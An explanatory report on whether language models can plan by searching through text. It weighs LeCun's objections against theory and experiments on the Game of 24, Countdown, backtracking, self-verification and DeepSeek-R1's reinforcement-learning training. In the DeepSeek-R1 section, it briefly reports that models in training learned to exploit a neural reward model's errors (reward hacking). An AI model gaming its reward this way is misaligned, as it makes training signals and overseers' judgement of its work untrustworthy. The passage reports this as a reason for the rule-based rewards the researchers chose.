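# Planning by search in token space: how far language models get, and where the method stops

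## How a language model can search through text, and the claim about its limits

Search in token space is a way of solving problems with a language model. The model writes several possible solutions or next steps as text, and some kind of check determines which to keep, extend or drop. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Token space is the set of all token sequences the model could write.

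Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to planning and what its limits are. The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He grants that language models do well at programming and mathematics, but argues that the reasons for their success there do not apply to most other problems. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

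### One token at a time

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how they generate text. The network turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. A stack of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, and a small network transforms each list separately. The model uses the last position's final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the model produces a token that marks the end.

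One such run is a forward pass. A model with L layers makes L rounds of revision per pass, however hard the question is. A longer prompt requires more computation, but each layer does the extra computation in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a circuit that gets wider with more input but never deeper. The model therefore takes the same number of successive steps to produce the first token of an answer about a forty-digit number as it does for the number 7.

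LeCun treated this as a basic defect. In his March 2024 lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he objects to "a constant number of computational steps between input and output" and concludes that such models "do not really plan". The description is right for a single token but wrong for an answer that comes after intermediate text, because every token the model writes goes back in as input and adds another pass through the model.

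### What a chain of thought adds

The intermediate text is the chain of thought, which lets a model work through a problem in steps. For example, suppose five cups stand in a row and a model has to find their final order after a hundred instructions that each rearrange them. If it has to answer immediately, it must process all hundred instructions within its L layers, but if it can write down the current arrangement after each instruction, it only has to make one easy update at a time.

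He and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, with sixty permitted rearrangements of five objects. They trained small transformers from scratch, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 instructions. The models that wrote out the running result solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased that text before the final answer, accuracy fell to one in sixty, the same as guessing.

Feng and colleagues had already proved a general result of this kind for two school exercises, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a system of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime so that each number fits in one token. No transformer of fixed depth can answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. The proof assumes that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which complexity theorists widely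 believe but nobody has proved. TC⁰ covers what circuits of constant depth can compute, including a transformer's forward pass, while NC¹ circuits may get deeper as the input grows. The difficulty comes more from the order of the work than from the amount, because some steps need the results of others and a single forward pass can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

The same paper then constructs transformers of constant size that solve both exercises by writing out the derivation. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations. The paper attributes the benefit of writing out the derivation to "effective depth". Because outputs are fed back as inputs, the depth of the whole computation is proportional to the length of the derivation.

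Feng and colleagues also trained models to see whether training would find a solution like the one constructed on paper. Three-layer transformers trained on worked examples scored close to perfect on both exercises and on two textbook problems in dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller overlapping ones in order. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. A correct derivation for a system of five equations took about 500 tokens. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. But each training set held a million problems, with the steps already laid out in the right format. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn to carry out a procedure it has been shown, but not that it can discover one.

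How much power does a chain of a given length buy? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, answered this by counting intermediate tokens, t(n), against the length n of the input. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory:

- With no intermediate tokens, a transformer cannot follow every finite-state machine (a process that moves among a fixed number of conditions, as the cups do). Nor can it decide in general whether a network of one-way links has a route from one point to another.
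- A number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of n changes little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which it helps.
- A number proportional to n is enough to follow any finite-state machine, and one proportional to n² is enough to settle the question about routes.
- If the number may be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

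The general statement behind the list is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do a task in t(n) steps, some transformer can do it with t(n) intermediate tokens. Conversely, if a transformer can do a task with t(n) intermediate tokens, a Turing machine can do it in not much more than t(n)² or n² steps, whichever is larger. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored.

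The question about routes is a simple planning problem if the points are situations and the links are actions, because a route is then a plan. So a transformer that writes enough can, in principle, plan its way through a map written out for it. But the theorem is about what some setting of the model's weights could compute, with an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered architecture. Training may never reach that setting. Most planning problems also come as a set of rules with no map. Twenty on-off switches have more than a million settings, and each further switch doubles the number. A chain of any practical length can visit only a small fraction of them, so there has to be some way to choose which ones.

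Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In experiments by He and colleagues on large open-weight reasoning models, erasing the chains lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. These results show that the tested models depend on their chains. They don't show that every model must, because nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do on such problems.

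### A generator and an evaluator

A long chain gives a model room to compute in sequence, but search also needs a source of candidates and a way of judging them. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus* between LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, traces the idea back to the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. They based it on the principle that search can solve any problem if one can check a proposed solution. But for most interesting problems the number of candidates grows exponentially, as the number of possible routes does when a salesman has more cities to visit.

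In chess, a typical position allows about thirty moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means considering about 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play. If a generator proposes only the three most promising moves at each turn, 81 lines remain. An evaluator then scores the positions at the ends of those lines, and the program plays the move that leads to the best position for it, assuming the opponent replies well. The program can miss a winning move because the generator never proposed it or because the evaluator scored a losing line higher.

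The simplest way to search with a language model is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N complete answers and the evaluator keeps the one it scores highest. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. High coverage is of little use by itself, because an answer picked at random from the 300 is still right only 1% of the time.

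The evaluator also needs a very low error rate when correct candidates are rare. Suppose 1% of candidates are correct, and the evaluator accepts all of them along with 1% of the wrong ones. Correct answers then make up 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about half, of what it accepts, because there are 99 wrong candidates for every correct one. On harder problems, correct candidates are rarer, so this share is even lower for the same error rate.

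Sources disagree on whether chain of thought counts as search. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list it as a search method, alongside best-of-N and beam search (which carries forward a few of the best partial answers at each step), but LeCun does not count it. His usage seems better for a chain that only runs forwards. But a model can also try an approach, reach a contradiction, and go back to try another within the same chain, in which case the generator and the evaluator both operate within a single text.

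### Planning, and lists that look like plans

Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from one state to a goal, by predicting their consequences before taking them. In LeCun's equivalent definition, a world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action, and an optimisation procedure looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. His 2024 slides allow several such procedures, including the older methods of graph search and dynamic programming.

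The slides use the example of a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The steps are to go down to the street, take a taxi to the airport and board a plane. A model trained on thousands of accounts of travel can write that list without predicting the outcome of any step, and the list may well be right. But a model that is only reciting the list will write the same one when circumstances change. If the flight leaves in forty minutes and the drive takes an hour, someone who is planning would work out the arrival time, see that the taxi will get there too late and look for a later flight.

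This is LeCun's main complaint, and others have gone further. *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues that a chain of thought is "constrained imitation" of reasoning that the model met in training. The strong form of this view is hard to reconcile with the cup experiment, where the written arrangements hold intermediate results and the model loses the answer without them. A model may well have learned the procedure by imitation, as schoolchildren learn long division, and still compute something when it follows it. A better way to find out whether a given model plans is to give it problems on which the familiar list fails and check whether its actions reach the goal.

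*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), a reply to LeCun, argues that a language model is already a limited world model. The model's states are sequences of tokens, and its only action is to append another token. This is formally correct, but predicting the next token amounts to predicting the world only to the extent that the text records the state of the world. In the cup problem, the written arrangement is the entire state, whereas most of what matters on the way to the airport is not written down anywhere.

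### LeCun's claim

"There's no search in a pure LLM," LeCun told Manyika. He said some systems do search, by having the model produce many token sequences while a separate network rates them and picks the best. He called this generate-and-select, a very primitive form of search, and he no longer counts such systems as pure language models. If the outputs are programs or proofs, "you can run and check them", but more often, he said, a person has to judge. He also thinks the search should run over abstract representations of a situation, not over language, and he hopes to build this with world models.

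In an interview by Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he gave a different reason for the success in code and mathematics. He said that in those two fields "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". For everyday common sense and planning, he said, language models are "just never going to get there". He called chain of thought a very inefficient way of coercing a text predictor into something like reasoning. This is a milder criticism than the one in his slides, since an inefficient method can still work if computing gets cheap enough.

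LeCun has a stake in the matter, because he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models and, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, raised a reported $1 billion at the start. His position has also changed. The 2024 slides listed mathematics, reasoning and planning among the things language models are not good for, but by 2026 mathematics was one of his two exceptions. This could be a retreat in the face of results, or it could reflect a change in the systems, since a model with search and heavy training on checkable answers is not what he was criticising in 2024. Both readings seem fair to me as far as they go, and they make it more important to state beforehand what the claim rules out.

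LeCun did not change his mind when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports his answer that an AI which still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. In an earlier debate with LeCun, covered by The Decoder, the Google physicist Adam Brown pointed to Mathematical Olympiad problems that models had solved without having seen them in training. This is good evidence against the view that models only memorise, but it does not challenge LeCun's boundary, because Olympiad problems are also mathematics.

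His two reasons, that code and proofs can be checked and that they consist of symbols, lead to the same prediction for code and proofs but to different predictions for other tasks. A short story consists of symbols, but no program can check whether it is good. Balancing a cup doesn't really involve manipulating symbols, but a robot's camera can confirm that the cup is upright. If being checkable is what matters, models should struggle with the story and might learn to balance the cup, whereas the reverse should hold if symbols are what matter.

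Taken apart, the claim makes four predictions that evidence could overturn:

- A language model by itself does not search. This is wrong if a model writing a single text, with no outside program to help it, tries alternatives, abandons the bad ones and solves more problems as a result.
- A language model cannot predict the consequences of actions. It should then fail at puzzles with simple, fully stated rules, and fail more often as the plans get longer or the puzzles less familiar. The 2024 slides offer one reason: if each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000 that is 37%. The formula assumes that the model never notices a mistake and repairs it.
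- Generating many candidates pays off only where an exact check can sort them. The gain from extra candidates should shrink as the check gets worse.
- Text is the wrong medium for search. Even with a good check, searching through text should lose to searching through abstract representations, most clearly where the outcome turns on physical details that no text records.

### Four kinds of check

The word "checkable" doesn't specify when a check is available. A check may exist while a model is learning but not when someone uses it. The report compares the following nine cases by which of four kinds of check each system had.

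An exact, automatic check can run while the model is solving the problem. The Riemann proof is the extreme example. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate. The tests that programmers write for their code are also automatic but usually not sound, because a faulty program can pass all of them, which makes it a false positive.

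Other checks are available only in training. Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 reward the model when its answer matches a known one, but a user with a new problem has no known answer to compare against. If the model can still solve such problems, then it needed the check only to learn the skill, which would considerably weaken the third prediction.

A model can also check its own work by rereading it or scoring its own candidates, or a second model can act as judge. Such checks can be applied to any problem that can be written as text. But the judge may miss the same kinds of errors that the writer makes, and then extra candidates mostly give it more chances to pick a wrong answer that looks right.

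The remaining kind of verdict comes from the world after someone has acted, for example when a forecast comes true or a glass lands on the floor. It concerns the outcome itself rather than a description of it, but it arrives late, sometimes after the action has done harm. A surgeon can't repeat an operation 300 times and keep the best result, as a model can with samples of text. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

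## The Game of 24: search run by an outside program, and search written out by the model

In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. Each puzzle is small enough to work through by hand, and a short program can check an answer exactly. Researchers have tested several ways of searching with a language model on the same set of puzzles, which makes the methods easier to compare.

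### One puzzle by hand

Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step replaces two numbers with the result of one operation, so three numbers remain, then two, then one. A search might go like this:

1. Try 10 × 13 = 130, which leaves 4, 9 and 130. The 130 looks too large to bring down to 24, so drop this branch without exploring it. This is called pruning.
2. Try 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. Nothing looks wrong, so carry on.
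3. From there, 13 − 10 = 3 leaves 3 and 13, and no operation on those gives 24. Go back one step, which is called backtracking.
4. Try 13 + 13 = 26, which leaves 10 and 26. That fails too, as does every other way of continuing from 10, 13 and 13. Go back to the four original numbers.
5. Try 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
6. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.
7. Check the whole expression: (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) uses each number once and equals 24.

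The pruning in step 1 was a guess. It was correct, but the pruned branch comes close to 24, since 130 ÷ 4 − 9 is 23.5. Step 2 is harder to judge because the arithmetic is right and the move is legal, yet no continuation reaches 24. The sure way to find that out is to try every continuation.

Trying every possibility isn't much work for a computer. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair has six possible results because order matters in subtraction and division. That gives 36 first steps, each with 18 possible second steps, each of which has six possible final steps. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) puts the whole tree at no more than 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states.

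### Tree of Thoughts

In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model both proposes the steps and judges them. An ordinary program keeps track of the tree and decides what to ask the model next. On the Game of 24 it works in rounds:

1. The program gives the model the numbers still available and asks for possible next operations, along with the numbers each would leave.
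2. For each proposal, the program asks the model in a separate call whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The program keeps the five states with the best ratings and discards the rest.
4. After three rounds one number is left, and the model writes the steps as a single expression.

This version never backtracks, so it can't recover a good state that gets a poor rating. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles with Tree of Thoughts, compared with 4% with a plain chain of thought. Tree of Thoughts used about 100 model calls per puzzle.

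Newer models depend less on an outside search program. In *CORE*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 200 puzzles from the same collection, and it solved 61% with one chain of thought and 88% with Tree of Thoughts. Tree search also now uses fewer tokens. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% accuracy using 15,300 tokens, with a variant that explores fewer bad regions.

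### Having the model write the search program

Katz and colleagues objected that Tree of Thoughts lacks two guarantees of ordinary search algorithms. A sound search returns only valid solutions, and a complete one always finds a solution if there is one. Tree of Thoughts is not sound, because the model can propose a step with wrong arithmetic. It is also not complete, because the limit of five states can discard the only branch that leads to a solution. A program that checked every step would restore soundness, but Katz and colleagues point out that such a program could probably also generate the steps without the model.

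They therefore asked GPT-4 to write that program as two short Python functions, a method they call Thought of Search. The successor function takes a list of numbers and returns every list that one operation can produce. The goal test reports whether a list contains a single number equal to 24. A person who understands the puzzle checks the code and asks for corrections. A standard breadth-first search then uses the functions to look for a solution, examining all states one step away before any that are two steps away.

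GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 exchanges to write a correct successor function and one to write a correct goal test. Katz and colleagues repeated the procedure five times and ran each version on all 1,362 puzzles in the collection. Every version solved 1,361 of them and reported that the remaining one had no solution. Each full run took between 1.92 and 6.83 seconds, while a single call to GPT-4 took about seven.

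Thought of Search made an average of 2.2 model calls for the whole collection of puzzles. Tree of Thoughts makes up to 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 calls per puzzle, or about 102,000 for the collection, if it keeps five states, tries five continuations of each and takes three steps.

Generated code still needs careful checking. The goal test printed in the paper checks whether the last number is exactly 24. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but rounding makes Python compute it as slightly less than 24, so the test would reject a correct answer. This may be why the programs found one puzzle unsolvable. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the human checker with unit tests, small automatic tests of each function, which can miss errors they don't cover. The paper reports 100% accuracy on every kind of puzzle tried.

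A successor function is a world model in LeCun's sense, because it predicts the next state from a state and an action. Here a language model wrote the function from a description of the rules, which counts against his view that language models can't supply the consequences of actions. But the search ran over lists of numbers in a conventional program and beat search through text by a wide margin, which supports his view that text is a poor medium for the search itself.

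The approach also depends on being able to write the rules down. Katz and colleagues got perfect results on small crosswords too, but they gave the program ten possible answers to each clue, always including the right one. Tree of Thoughts had to get its candidates from the model. Checking that crossing words share a letter is easy to program, but one would want a language model to think of words that fit a clue.

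### Search inside a single text

In both methods an outside program runs the search. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, instead trained a model to write out the whole search as text, including the mistakes. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target can vary, with four input numbers and targets from 10 to 100.

The training data are records of twelve search strategies run on 500,000 problems. The strategies were built from breadth-first search and depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. Simple rules of thumb guided the choice of branch, such as preferring numbers whose sum is close to the target. Each record lists the current numbers, the operation tried, the numbers left over, any return to an earlier state and the comparison with the target. Only 57% of the records end in a solution.

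In one problem, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The direct solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. The search record goes through thirty intermediate states before reaching a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, 30 − 12 = 18.

Gandhi and colleagues trained one small transformer on the search records and another on direct solutions to the same problems. On new sets of input numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems and the model trained on direct solutions solved 25.73%, even though the search-trained model had seen only about 285,000 correct solutions and the other had seen 500,000.

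This result is a clear counterexample to the claim that a language model by itself does not search. The model tried alternatives, dropped them and solved more problems, all within one text and without help from an outside program. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra tokens, since a search can run to 4,096 tokens while a direct solution is a single short attempt. A stricter comparison would let the model that gives direct solutions use as many tokens on repeated attempts. The result is also narrow, because the model could play only one game and its training depended on programs that could already play it.

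The experiment also weakens LeCun's argument from accumulating errors. The searching model made about two arithmetic mistakes per record on average. Either one would make a direct solution wrong, but a mistake on a branch the model later abandons doesn't affect the final answer.

Further training on the model's own successful searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches raised it by about six. (DeepSeek-R1 later used rewards for checkable answers to train a far larger model.) The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of problems on which the original search had failed. They also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the twelve strategies could solve, which means they were doing more than copying those strategies.

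### Invalid steps and dead ends

A model that searches in its own text has to notice when a branch has gone wrong. The error in 4 + 9 = 12 is clear from the equation alone, but 4 + 9 = 13 is a valid step that leads to a dead end in the puzzle above.

In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find routes through a fixed network of one-way links, which the models had to learn from example routes. They added examples in which a route used a link that doesn't exist, followed by a special token meaning "abort". On these examples, they trained the models only to predict the abort token, so the models learned to flag the bad link without learning to write it. When a model produces the token, an outside program discards the attempt and starts again.

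The trained models gave the abort token a probability of about 99% after an invalid link. Blocking the models' attention to the previous point on the route reduced this to under 1%. The models were therefore using both points to check whether a link joined them, and the abort token was not just a sign of general uncertainty.

The practical gains were moderate. In a three-number version of Countdown, restarting after an abort raised the share of valid answers by 8.2 percentage points, but the system still failed on 51% of problems. In mazes, the share of returned routes that crossed a wall fell from 22.5% to 13.7%. The share of routes that ended in the wrong place stayed at 20 to 23%, because every step in such a route can be legal.

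*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) examines dead ends. Its main test also used a network, but the model could see only the links leading out of its current position, so a wrong turn might become apparent several moves later. An exact checker labelled the failed branches, and the researchers trained the model to return to an earlier point from which it could still reach the goal. With only 300 training problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.7 percentage points more of the test problems than one trained on successful routes alone. On four-by-four Sudoku, the gain was 17 to 18 percentage points.

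The large gain on networks is partly due to the design of the task, in which backtracking is essential and the model is told when it reaches a dead end. Beresnev and colleagues cite evidence that backtracking doesn't help in every domain. They also found that if the software deletes a failed branch from the text, the model may try it again, so they left a short note on what failed and why.

### When the model judges its own answers

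Exact checkers labelled the failures in those experiments. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested what happens when the model judges its own answers. GPT-4 proposed an answer, criticised it in a separate call, and used the criticism to try again, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with using a sound verifier, which for the Game of 24 was a program that evaluates the expression. They also tried giving no feedback and repeating the original question until the verifier accepted an answer.

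The table shows the share of 100 problems solved in the Game of 24 and in graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour.

| Procedure | Game of 24 | Graph colouring |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4's first answer | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-4 criticises and revises its answers | 3% | 2% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% |
| Sound verifier reports only that an answer is wrong | 36% | 38% |
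| Sound verifier reports the first error | 38% | 37% |
| 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier chooses | 28% | 40% |
| 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier chooses | 42% | 44% |

Self-criticism made both results worse. (It helped in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, but less than a sound verifier did.) The details of the feedback hardly mattered. Most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. Stechly and colleagues conclude that such models are best used to generate ideas for external verifiers to check, an arrangement known as LLM-Modulo.

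In a separate test, GPT-4 classified 87% of Game of 24 expressions correctly, accepting 10.4% of the wrong ones and rejecting 20.7% of the correct ones. But correct candidates were rare. If only 5% of candidates are correct, these error rates mean that only about 29% of the answers GPT-4 accepts are correct. In graph colouring, it rejected 95.8% of correct solutions, so the loop kept replacing correct answers with new guesses.

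Repeated sampling solved fewer puzzles than a simple calculation of coverage would predict. If the model had a 5% chance of solving every puzzle on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would solve 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, of the puzzles. The actual figure was 42%, because some puzzles are much easier for the model than others, and further attempts do little for those it almost never solves.

Tree of Thoughts also relied on GPT-4's judgement, yet it reached 74% on the same range of puzzles. One likely reason is that it had GPT-4 rate partial solutions, with two or three numbers left, and kept five of them at a time, so one bad rating didn't have to end the search. An evaluator that is too unreliable to decide when to stop can still help decide where to look next. Tree of Thoughts also made about four times as many calls as the 25 fresh attempts.

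### Jumping back to the decision at fault

Ordinary backtracking returns to the most recent choice that still has untried alternatives. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) explains that solvers for logic problems have long been able to do better by tracing a failure to the earlier decision that caused it and returning directly to that decision.

Suppose a program is colouring a map with three colours. It colours Austria red, Hungary green and Italy blue, then colours ten countries elsewhere before it reaches Slovenia, which borders the first three and so has no colour left. Ordinary backtracking would first change the last of those ten countries, which has nothing to do with the problem, and might try many combinations before it got back to Italy. A conflict-directed search would skip the ten countries and go straight back to Italy.

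CORE, which Song and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this to language models. The model proposes one decision at a time. When the verifier rejects a decision, it returns a conflict core, a set of decisions that cannot all appear in the same valid solution. The program jumps back to the latest decision in the core, has the model propose a different one, and stores the core so that it never tries the same combination again.

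Song and colleagues prove that the method is complete, and never discards a valid solution, under six conditions:

- Every stored core really does rule out a solution.
- The number of options at each step and the number of steps are finite.
- The model eventually proposes every legal option at a state to which the search returns.
- The verifier never rejects the beginning of a valid solution.
- The final check accepts all valid solutions and nothing else.
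- The search doesn't run out of budget.

A language model sampled a few times can easily violate the third condition, and any practical system limits its search. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee success in the experiments with language models, where the program requested four candidates per decision and stopped after 32 verifier calls.

Song and colleagues measured the reduction in verifier calls on 2,000 graph-colouring problems, using a simple program in place of the language model so that every method received the same proposals. At 30 points, the median number of calls fell from 223.5 with ordinary backtracking to 134.5, a reduction of 39.8%. The reduction was 35.0% at 36 points, but only 3.1% at 18 points, where little goes wrong.

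With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the proposer, CORE solved 92% of the 200 Game of 24 puzzles and Tree of Thoughts solved 88%, a difference of eight puzzles. Across five kinds of task, including school mathematics and programming, CORE solved an average of 75.9% with 10.9 verifier calls per problem, compared with 72.5% and 18.6 calls for Tree of Thoughts.

The computation needed to explain an error varies a great deal between problems. In graph colouring, finding a conflict takes little computation because the verifier only has to check a point's neighbours. In the paper's Game of 24 example, the verifier identifies the first operation as the error after trying every continuation and finding that none gives 24, and a verifier that can do this could have solved the puzzle without the model.

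Song and colleagues also ran a version with uncertified cores, which are guesses about what went wrong. These guesses could guide the search but could not permanently rule anything out. Average success fell only from 75.9% to 74.9%, but verifier calls rose from 10.9 to 14.3. The final answers still had to pass the same checks, so the result supports using inexact judgement to direct a search, but not to certify its answers.

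## DeepSeek-R1: training a model to search in its own chain of thought

The model in *Stream of Search* learned from the records of programs that could already play Countdown. Most problems have no such records, but their final answers may still be easy to check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only that check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the model's weights are updated to make the text that led to right answers more likely. After training, the model responds to a new problem with one long chain of thought and an answer, without the check.

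### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model. The announcement gave few details of the training beyond "large-scale reinforcement learning", but it included scores on AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a number.

With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 9% with one attempt and 13% with the most common of 64. Voting among many short attempts thus added only 4 points to GPT-4o's score, while o1 led by 65 points with a single attempt and no outside selection.

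Accuracy also rose steadily as OpenAI gave o1 more training or more time per question. OpenAI's graphs plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. According to OpenAI, o1 had learned to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when one wasn't working. Outsiders could do little to confirm this, because users saw only a summary of the chain of thought.

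### From a checked answer to a training signal

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, along with its weights and an account of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, both built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had 671 billion parameters and had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. R1 went through several further stages of training. In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

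The reward for R1-Zero had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. A program determined the accuracy reward by comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or by running the model's code on a set of tests. The format reward only required the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer.

The researchers avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning because they had seen models in training learn to exploit such a network's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. They also left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. The remaining reasoning problems all had short answers or tests. They consisted of 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, including the Game of 24.

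The algorithm that turns rewards into updates is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for the model that chooses what to do.) For each question, the model samples a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

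$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

One of the paper's sample problems reduces to finding the positive whole number n for which √(n⁴ + 289) is also whole. The solution is n = 12, which gives 145. Suppose the model samples eight answers: 17, 12, 4, 17, 12, 1, 15 and 8. If the reward counts only accuracy, the two correct answers get 1 and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

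The advantages depend on how many of the eight are correct:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a strong effect on the model. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, the question contributes nothing to training, because there is no difference between the answers to learn from.

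The update then adjusts the model's weights θ to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. For an answer with an advantage of 1.73, raising ρᵢ from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.173 to the first term. The clip function removes any gain from moving ρᵢ past a limit set by ε, so a few lucky samples can't change the model too much at once. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which the researchers replaced every 400 updates.

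The formula does not identify which steps of an answer were good. Suppose that in one of the two correct texts, the model first tries n = 17, finds that 83,810 is not a square, drops the idea and factors the equation. The update makes the whole text more likely, including the failed attempt, the check and the change of approach. Over thousands of questions, habits that are more frequent in correct answers than in wrong ones should become more common.

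PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict from an unfinished answer how well the finished one will score. Guo and colleagues note that this is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO avoids the problem by scoring only finished answers. In each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training updates, they sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The training took about 101,000 hours of processor time, or roughly $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the cost of the base model.

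### What the models learned

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Voting among several answers raised it to 86.7%. The average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Part of this growth came after 8,200 updates, when the researchers doubled the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after 8,000.

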